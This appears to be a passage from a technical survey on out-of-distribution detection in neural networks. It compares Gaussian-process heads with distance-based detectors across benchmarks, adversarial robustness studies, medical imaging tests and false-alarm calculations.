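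A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th closest training vector and requires no assumptions about the shape of the classes. DDU fits a separate Gaussian to each class and scores an input by the negative log density of the mixture. Unlike the other detectors, DDU needs a specially trained network because it applies SNGP's spectral normalization.

The table gives the approximate storage for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, using the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

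| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class averages, one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | All training feature vectors | 10 GB |
| DDU | 1,000 class averages, 1,000 covariance matrices | 17 GB |
| SNGP, shared covariance | One random projection, one covariance matrix | 13 MB |

With about 1,200 images per class, DDU also has too little data to determine a covariance matrix over 2,048 features, so the estimate depends heavily on how the user regularizes it.

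### How the distances relate to GP variance

A GP with the linear kernel $k(h,h')=h^{\top}h'$ has a variance much like a squared Mahalanobis distance. Stack the $n$ training feature vectors as the rows of $H$ and set the noise variance to 1. The Woodbury identity turns the standard variance formula into

$$v(h)=h^{\top}(H^{\top}H+I)^{-1}h .$$

Mucsányi and colleagues write SNGP's variance in this form, with random cosine features in place of $h$.

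In the two-feature example with 100 training points, $H^{\top}H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Adding the regularizer $I$ raises these to 101 and 2. A test vector of length 3 then has a variance of $9/101$ if it points along the first feature and $9/2$ if it points along the second.

| Direction of the test vector | Squared Mahalanobis distance | GP variance, 100 points | GP variance, 10,000 points |
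|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with variance 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Feature with variance 0.01 | 900 | 4.5 | 0.09 |

The second vector's score is 100 times the first's for the Mahalanobis distance and about 50 times for the GP with 100 points. The GP's ratio is lower because the regularizer matters most in directions where the data vary little. With 10,000 points, the GP's ratio is 99 and the two scores are almost proportional.

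This example qualifies the objection that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. Both variances shrink greatly but keep their order, so the AUROC need not fall when the variance is the detection score. A detector based on class probabilities loses the signal, because such small variances barely change the probabilities. Li and colleagues used the top class probability in the experiment that supports their objection.

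The linear GP also differs from the Mahalanobis distance in measuring distance from the origin instead of from the mean of the data. For example, with a single feature of mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and 100 training points, a test input at 0 gets a variance of exactly zero, while a typical input at 10 gets 0.01. Appending a constant 1 to every feature vector mostly fixes this, raising the variance at 0 to 0.50 and leaving the variance at 10 at 0.01.

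A linear GP cannot detect a gap between two clusters. If half the data lie at −5 and half at 5, it gives the empty midpoint a lower variance than either cluster. SNGP's cosine features can give the gap a high variance. The Mahalanobis distance also detects the gap if the two clusters belong to different classes, because it measures from the nearest class average.

With a squared-exponential kernel, GP variance is closer to a nearest-neighbour score. If only one training example is near enough to affect the variance, the variance rises with the distance to that example, so both methods rank inputs in the same order. Nearest-neighbour distance keeps growing far from the data, where the GP's variance levels off.

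### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues report results for nearly 40 methods on the same data splits. The methods include distances, logit scores, special training and data augmentation, but no GP layer or head. For ImageNet, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD group contains plants and animals (iNaturalist), textures and the varied OpenImage-O set.

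The table gives the average AROC in percent for some detectors that work on an already trained network. The networks are convolutional, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH removes many of an input's feature activations before computing the logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
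| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

None of these six detectors is best on every benchmark. On near-OOD images, nearest-neighbour distance does best for CIFAR-10 but worse than the top class probability for ImageNet, while ASH is worst for CIFAR-10 and best for ImageNet. The plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance for ImageNet, and subtracting the background distance raises its score by more than 21 points.

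These figures are hard to compare with published GP results because the networks and the exact OOD sets differ. In the SNGP papers, a GP head on a Wide ResNet scored about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Nearest-neighbour distance scores about the same here with an ordinary ResNet-18 and no change to training. Ranking a GP head against these detectors would require running it on OpenOOD's networks and splits.

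### Rankings on transformers

Li and colleagues compared detectors on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Their hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs of other object classes. On the ResNets, the relative Mahalanobis distance outperformed the plain version, as it did in OpenOOD. On the transformers, it performed about the same or slightly worse. ViM, which combines features with logits, showed the same pattern. A ranking of detectors on convolutional networks may therefore not hold for a transformer with a GP head.

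Switching to a transformer did not by itself improve detection. With the top probability as the score, a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual 95% threshold, and a small vision transformer accepted 80%. A much larger transformer, pretrained without labels on a very large collection of images, still accepted 56%. Scoring the larger model by its highest logit instead reduced this to 45%.

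Much of the Mahalanobis distance's difficulty in detecting OOD inputs comes from features that do not help separate them from familiar ones. Suppose OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by 5 standard deviations in one direction and have the same distribution in all others. With 10 independent features, the squared distance has an AUROC of about 0.99. With 768 features, a common size for a vision transformer, random variation in the other 767 directions reduces the AUROC to about 0.67.

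Li and colleagues confirmed this by using the OOD images to choose the detector's directions. Keeping only the best 32 to 256 directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance. A GP head has the same problem, because its kernel adds up differences over all features. Learning a separate length-scale for each feature would not solve it, because the training labels show which features help classify familiar inputs, not which will reveal unfamiliar inputs.

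### An independent test of GP heads

Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 uncertainty methods, including SNGP and a GP head without spectral normalization. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method and ran the best settings five times. Their "OOD" images are ImageNet photographs with moderate noise, blur and other corruptions, so the test measures sensitivity to shift, not recognition of unknown classes.

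The Mahalanobis detector ranked first, but it had trained on corrupted images of the same severity. Ensembles did better than it at the next severity level, and it did worse than an ordinary network at the two highest levels. DDU ranked last, with an AUROC of 0.675, and had also done poorly on corrupted images in the tests by Postels and colleagues. Spectral normalization was therefore not enough to make DDU's density useful.

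The study also tests whether these methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A GP head produces many sampled predictions for one image. Their average entropy should measure ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty), and their disagreement should measure lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). On ImageNet, the two measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce such samples. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

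The way a GP head turns variance into disagreement would produce such a correlation. In a two-class model whose logit has a variance of 1, the disagreement between sampled predictions is about 0.09 when the mean logit is 0 and about 0.01 when it is 4, because the same noise hardly moves a confident prediction. The disagreement is seven times larger near the border between classes, even though the input is equally unfamiliar in both cases.

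With the GP head, average entropy detected corrupted images clearly better than disagreement did, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen such scores for each method, including the variance of the logits, and reported the best, which gives sampling methods more chances to do well than a detector with a single score.

When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the variance of SNGP's class probabilities on test images fell by a factor of 43, compared with a factor of four for an ensemble. Some decrease is appropriate because the test images come from the same distribution as the training data, but it leaves SNGP's sampled predictions almost identical.

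The Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's uncertainty gave the best separation between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance also had no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. To measure unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately, a distance plus the usual entropy may work better than the two outputs of one GP head.

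### Distances between tokens in text

A language model produces one vector per token, and detectors usually average these into a single vector. Averaging can hide the difference between familiar and OOD text, a problem that image benchmarks mostly avoid. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar sequence has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while each OOD sequence has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to about zero, so a detector that measures the distance between averages cannot tell them apart. A GP head that receives averaged features would fail in the same way.

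Their method, AP-OOD, starts from the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions $w_j$. It learns these directions and replaces the plain average with attention. For a sequence with token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$, direction $j$ gives the pooled value

$$p_j=\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_{js}\,w_j^{\top}z_s,\qquad a_{js}=\frac{e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_s}}{\sum_{r}e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_r}} .$$

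The method computes the same quantity over all the training tokens together, giving $\tilde p_j$, and defines the distance as $\sum_j(p_j-\tilde p_j)^2$. If $\beta=0$, every token has equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as features, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. A larger $\beta$ lets a few tokens dominate. Training keeps the language model frozen and makes the distance small for familiar sequences, with a penalty that prevents the directions from shrinking to zero.

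Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarize BBC articles and one trained to translate English into French. The table gives results in percent for the input's token vectors, averaged over the OOD sets. Deep SVDD learns a mapping that gathers familiar inputs around one point.

| Detector | Summaries, AUROC | Summaries, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
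| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 39.7 | 71.0 | 80.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.4 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 80.3 |
| Deep SVDD | 91.6 | 27.8 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| AP-OOD | 98.9 | 4.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |

AP-OOD's large gain on summaries comes mostly from other news sources, which are the near-OOD case. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share wrongly accepted fell from 92% with the Mahalanobis distance to 13% with AP-OOD. Attention pooling may detect these articles by finding a few telltale tokens, such as a publisher's standard phrases. The improvement on translation is modest, and AP-OOD still accepts three quarters of OOD inputs there.

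The comparison includes no GP, but AP-OOD compares individual tokens with reference directions fixed by training, much as SGPA compares them with its global keys. GP attention was supposed to provide this kind of comparison. AP-OOD does so without retraining the transformer, and computing its score takes much less time than running the transformer's encoder.

### Faults in the test sets

Many OOD sets contain objects from the training classes. A photograph of a room from a scenery dataset, for example, may show a chair from one of the ImageNet classes. If 10% of an OOD set consists of such images, a detector that correctly treats them like any familiar image can reach an AUROC of only about 0.95, while a detector that flags them by mistake can score higher. The NINCO dataset, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", consists of images selected by hand to avoid this. For the CIFAR benchmarks,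 Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a scenery dataset because they overlapped with the training classes.

Image processing can also make OOD images easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, whose obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Bui and colleagues included resized LSUN among the four OOD sets they used to test correlated GP attention, so their averages partly reflect sensitivity to those artefacts. Chen and colleagues tested their per-class GPs on images of house numbers only 32 pixels wide, which had to be enlarged about tenfold to match ImageNet photographs. The resulting blur should have made these images easier to detect, but the method caught only 18% of them.

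Researchers have also tuned detectors on the same OOD images used for testing, and Zhang and colleagues cite the original Mahalanobis detector as an example. To avoid this, they reserve separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. The first version of *OpenOOD* did not fully separate the classes, since some of the outlier images available for training shared classes with the test images.

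The Mahalanobis baselines of Chen and colleagues show how much the tuning rule matters. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector used OOD labels and had a higher AUROC than the GPs on all six OOD sets, but at the chosen threshold it detected only 11% of the images in one set of scenes, compared with 31% for the GPs. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues averaged the detector's results over many settings instead of choosing one, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5 against ordinary photographs, which any working detector should separate from digits. Neither test compares the GPs with a sensibly configured Mahalanobis detector that has not seen OOD data.

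### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner test sets would not solve the main problem. In their view, a feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and a score from the logits measures how uncertain the model's predicted label is, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

The answers differ in some simple cases. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy but gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified many dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Even a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was so confident about images of striped textures that scores from its logits did little better than chance at detecting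 them.

One of their language examples is less convincing. They took a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a dataset of image captions. The logit scores missed about 95% of the OOD examples. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers may be correct.

Their mathematical argument applies to densities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD rises with the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of familiar inputs. A detector that models only $p(x)$ lacks the numerator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact $p(x)$ flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only large positive values gives 0.92.

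Training on examples of outliers, a common remedy, also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra "unknown" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly labeled similar objects, such as bottles and cans, as unknown, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of the known classes. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outliers improved most detection results but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

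Any detector built without OOD examples, including one that uses distance scores, has to assume something about OOD inputs. If they are spread evenly over the feature space, $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ is constant and ranking by low density is exactly right. This assumption fails for the dogs, which cluster where the cats are. It also depends on the choice of features, because stretching one axis can change whether inputs are evenly spread.

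Li and colleagues estimate the "irreducible" error of a set of features by training a linear classifier to separate familiar inputs from OOD ones, but other methods can sometimes separate the same features with less error. For example, if familiar features lie around 0 and OOD features lie around −5 and 5, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while the distance from 0 separates them almost perfectly. The estimate of more than 5% for their largest transformer could therefore be too high.

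The objection is strongest when the user must know specifically that an input is of an unknown kind. If a hospital instead wants a person to review every unreliable answer, flagging an ambiguous scan is useful even though the scan is in-distribution.

Only half of the objection applies to GP variance. The variance formula does not contain the labels of nearby examples, so in an exact GP an ambiguous input surrounded by training data gets a low variance. But GP variance still fails when features collapse, as with the dogs and cats, and so does the Mahalanobis distance.

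### What a GP still adds

A GP's variance depends on the amount of training data. In the two-feature example, a vector of length 3 along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 whether the training set contains 5 examples or 5,000, but the GP's variance is 1.5 with 5 examples and 0.002 with 5,000. This dependence is useful when some kinds of input are rare in training, although it also means more false alarms for rare but legitimate inputs.

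The GP's regularizer may also help. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a Mahalanobis-type detector with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to the training features got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Adding $I$ to $H^{\top}H$ has a similar effect on a GP, but the effect shrinks as the data grow. With ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it would hardly matter unless the user scaled $I$ up a lot. A user can also regularize a Mahalanobis distance directly, without a GP.

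The clearest advantage of a GP head is that it adjusts the prediction itself, lowering its confidence as the variance rises. This can improve calibration even where detection barely changes. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score has no natural link to the class probabilities, so the user must choose a threshold and decide what to do with flagged inputs. However, these scores are easier to add to a pretrained transformer when the goal is only to flag inputs, and in the text-classification tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance was better than SNGP at finding errors.

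## Hostile inputs and shifts in real data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The benchmark images in the previous sections included none. Early tests suggested that a GP head gives some protection against such inputs, but the protection mostly disappeared once researchers chose the changes to lower the model's uncertainty as well. GP layers have had some success with shifts in medical data, which are usually accidental. But they have also flagged ordinary samples from another laboratory, which matters because users must choose a threshold before they know how their data will change.

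### Early results on hybrid networks

*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) describes a convolutional network with a sparse GP on top, the two trained together. Bradshaw and colleagues ran a standard search for small changes to an image that would alter the predicted label. Against the GP network, the search failed on 381 of 1,000 MNIST digits and 207 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It never failed against an ordinary convolutional network. Successful changes also had to be larger, on average, for the GP network. But Bradshaw and colleagues ran the search with its default settings and warn that tuning might make it more effective. In a simpler test on CIFAR-10, they found both networks very fragile.

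They suggest that the difference arises because, with a linear last layer, moving away from one class means moving towards another. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel is confident only near its training data, so moving away from one class may lead to a region without training data, where the prediction is close to uniform. This works best when the classes form separate clusters, as digits tend to do, and less well on CIFAR-10.

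The same paper tests digit classifiers trained on MNIST on digits from other sources. The GP reduced the NLL from 9.6 to 2.8 on Semeion, another handwritten set, and from 4.7 to 2.2 on house numbers. A uniform guess gives 2.3. Accuracy was only about 30% in all four cases, so the NLL fell because the errors were less confident. Part of the improvement may not be due to the GP itself, because its output layer gives every class a probability of at least 0.0001, which limits the NLL of any single prediction to 9.1. The ordinary network's average NLL on Semeion was above that limit, so setting the same minimum probability would have lowered it too.

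*How Wrong Am I?* (2017) reported similarly encouraging results for plain GPs, where simple uncertainty thresholds rejected many adversarial examples.

### Changes that target the uncertainty

These tests altered inputs to change the label, without regard to the uncertainty. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that would produce a confident wrong label without raising the GP's uncertainty above its original level. They found one for every input they tried, on small two-class tasks with spam, digits and clothing, although the confidence often fell just short of their 0.95 target. The limit on uncertainty hardly made the changes larger. For telling 3s from 8s, the average change per feature was 0.030 with the limit and 0.029 without it. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of the altered inputs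 with low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), which studied another family of uncertainty-aware networks, found that uncertainty can reveal weak attacks, but that stronger attacks keep the uncertainty close to its value for the original input. Weak tests may therefore explain part of the early optimism.

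The most direct test of GP heads is *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022). They altered OOD images to make the model more confident, then measured the share that the model still rejected because its confidence was below 0.9. In the house-number images, no pixel changed by more than 1.6% of the brightness range. The CIFAR-10 models used a ResNet-18 and the MNIST models a small convolutional network, so none was a transformer. NotMNIST contains printed letters. DUQ measures an input's distance to a centre for each class.

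| Method | House numbers, original | House numbers, altered | NotMNIST, original | NotMNIST, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| DUE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| DUQ | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

SNGP lost nearly all its ability to reject house numbers. DUE kept most of its ability on house numbers but lost it completely on the letters, so a GP head does not give reliable protection. DUE may also have done well on house numbers because the search failed to find the worst change. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) warns that detectors can easily look robust when the search has no useful gradient to follow.

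The ensemble's figures are not directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues tested it with a weaker, single-step search. When they allowed larger changes to the house numbers, the ensemble rejected more of them, up to 76%, which suggests that the search was overshooting. The ensemble also accepted almost half of the unaltered house numbers. The study does not report how many familiar images each model rejects at the same threshold, so some of the high rejection rates may reflect low confidence in general.

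Transformers have the same weakness when the score is a feature distance. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using 128 altered CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set. Each pixel value could change by at most one brightness step out of 255.

| Score | AUROC, original images | AUROC, altered images |
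|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP similarity to class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scored the altered OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution images. Changes in the opposite direction made in-distribution images look OOD. The relative distance was the most robust score, perhaps because a shift in the features often changes both distances it compares, so part of the effect cancels. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped.

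Nearest-neighbour scores are also vulnerable to hostile inputs. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that small adversarial changes reduced the AUROC of one such score from above 75% to between 21% and 34%, even though it used features from large pretrained vision models.

### Why a score based on features can fail

A GP head's variance depends on the input only through its features. Suppose an OOD image has features two length-scales from the only training example. With a squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance of 0.1, its GP variance is 0.98, close to the prior value of 1. If a small change to the pixels moves the features onto the training example, the variance falls to 0.09. The GP formula is still working correctly, because the features now match the training example. Here a search finds the pixel change for one particular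 image, whereas feature collapse causes the same failure by accident. A nearest-neighbour distance would also fail, since it is computed from the same features.

Small changes to pixel values can change a feature a lot because an image has so many pixels. Take a feature that is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size and a weight vector of length 1. Changing each value by 0.016, randomly up or down, typically shifts the feature by 0.016. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the shift is 0.89, or 55 times larger. A network that is stable under camera noise can therefore still be easy to fool on purpose.

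Spectral normalization limits how far features can move, but usually not enough. The 12 residual blocks in the earlier example, each with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, can together stretch a distance by a factor of up to 130. A pixel change of length 0.89 could then move the features up to 115 length-scales.

The variance in SGPA has the same weakness, because it depends on queries that the network computes from the input. An attacker might have to move the queries of many tokens in several layers at once, which could be harder. The studies above test GP heads and distance scores, so they do not show whether SGPA is harder to fool.

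In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied large, visible changes to images that leave the model's correct prediction intact. Some of the altered photographs look like coloured noise, yet the convolutional networks still classified them with almost complete confidence. Detectors based on the top probability and the energy flagged none of these images, while one based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. But when Borji also chose the changes to keep the feature distance small, the altered images evaded the Mahalanobis detector and fooled the classifier just as often.

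### Adversarial training and certified detection

One defence is to include altered inputs in training. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, an adversarially trained ensemble rejected 98% of the original house numbers and 90% of the altered ones, but only 70% of the altered ones when the changes were four times as large. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that networks trained to resist changes to their predicted labels also give more secure uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

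If training also uses artificial outliers, their position matters. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) explains this using a single feature. For illustration, suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, real OOD inputs lie between 2 and 10, and a hostile change can move an input by 1. A threshold at 1 then catches every OOD input, even after the change. But if the training outliers all lie above 6, the threshold halfway between the two groups is 3.5, and OOD inputs between 2 and 4.5 can slip below it. Training outliers close to the familiar data keep the threshold low enough to catch these inputs.

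Certified detectors go further by proving a bound that holds for every change to the input up to a given size. The 2020 paper on certified detection calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence around each OOD image and uses it to compute a guaranteed minimum AUROC. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a certified detector with an ordinary classifier and loses almost no accuracy. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gets its guarantee by smoothing the classifier with random noise.

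*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a method that provably refuses every adversarial example within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original, but it also refuses some clean inputs. This kind of guarantee does not cover larger changes or natural OOD inputs whose features already look familiar.

Smoothing the score of an existing network takes less computation but protects less. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) scores 25 noisy copies of each image and combines the median score with a measure of its stability. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 brightness steps reduced the AUROC of the top probability to 3.8%. Smoothing raised it to 52.7%, and the best smoothed score reached 58.8%, which is still close to chance.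 The changes targeted the original score, not the smoothed one, so an attack on the full defence might do more damage.

### Brain scans

Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested GP layers on a more realistic task in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a network to label types of brain tissue in MRI scans of healthy people from the UK Biobank, then gave it 285 scans of patients with brain tumours. The network had three convolutional layers and was not a transformer.

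Each layer passes on a mean and a variance. The next layer's kernel compares these whole distributions, so a high variance in an early layer can affect later ones without random sampling. The OOD score for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is the part of the GP variance that grows with distance from the training data. KEP-SVGP omits this part of a sparse GP's variance.

Popescu and colleagues set the threshold using healthy scans and applied it unchanged to the patients. The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the flagged voxels overlap with the tumour. A score of 1 is a perfect match. OVA-DM is a distance-based classifier, and the autoencoder flags tissue that it cannot reconstruct well.

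| Share of healthy voxels flagged | GP layers | OVA-DM | DUQ | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The GP layers did best at every threshold, in one of the few tests that used the GP variance itself as the score. The autoencoder figures come from an earlier paper with a similar set-up. The comparison does not include an ensemble or a simple brightness threshold. A brightness threshold would be a useful baseline because tumours often look bright on this type of scan.

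The variance was not always a better score than entropy. In a similar network that Popescu and colleagues trained on MNIST, the variance was better at detecting house numbers (AUROC 0.98 versus 0.95) but worse at detecting NotMNIST images (0.82 versus 0.92).

### Microscope images and other field data

*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) compared SNGP with an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. All the models were ResNet-18s, and the OOD score came from the top probability. The table shows AUROC for some of the pairs.

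| Training images | Test images | Ordinary | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Blood cells | Brain plaques | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Brain plaques | Brain plaques, another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Brain plaques | Blood cells | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.905 |

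SNGP's largest gains are on images of heart tissue, which a person could also easily distinguish from the blood cells in the training data. The ordinary network usually assigns higher confidence to the heart tissue than to the blood cells.

The rows with the same kind of tissue test something else. The second set of plaque images looks much like the first and has the same classes, so an AUROC near 0.5 may be what a user wants. The second set of blood cells looks very different, and SNGP separates it almost perfectly. Whether that is a success depends on whether the model still classifies those cells correctly, which Meleti and Nirschl do not report.

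Neither medical study includes an ensemble. An ensemble did slightly better than SNGP in the simulated driving test by Postels and colleagues, and clearly better than SGPA in Chen and Li's test of transformers on rewired molecules.

### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and catches 80% of OOD ones. It raises 80 true alarms and misses 20 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, or 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are real.

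This would be a good detector by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 0.96 if both groups have Gaussian scores with the same spread. Raising the threshold until about half of the alarms are real would reduce the share of OOD inputs it catches from 80% to about 45%.

The 5% rate also holds only while normal inputs keep the distribution they had when the user set the threshold. A new scanner, camera or writing style can raise the scores of valid inputs. In the next table, which continues the example, the normal scores drift upwards while the detector still catches 80 OOD inputs.

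| Drift, in standard deviations | Normal inputs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 495 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 13% | about 1,250 | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | about 2,570 | 3% |

This effect could be large for the blood cells. Under the same Gaussian assumption, their AUROC of 0.981 means a threshold accepting 95% of the first laboratory's cells would flag about 90% of the second laboratory's.

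Even without drift, the threshold must come from data that the detector was not fitted on. Borji notes that setting the threshold on the fitting data understates the false-alarm rate of a Mahalanobis detector, because each example has pulled the fitted mean and covariance towards itself. With 512 Gaussian features and 5,000 fitting examples from one class, a threshold that accepts 95% of those examples would flag more than half of new examples from the same distribution. A GP has the same problem, because its variance is especially low at its training points.

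Recalibrating a detector on recent inputs can help it keep up with drift, but some of those inputs may be OOD. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that updates itself while limiting which inputs it can learn from. Without that limit, outliers made up more than 90% of the data the detector added to its reference set. With it, the average false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, even when the researchers moved the outliers' features towards familiar ones. However, the share of outliers caught fell from 62% to 22% when the outliers moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved three quarters of the way. A guaranteed false-alarm rate therefore does not guarantee that the detector still catches outliers, and checking whether it does requires a supply of recent inputs labelled by people.
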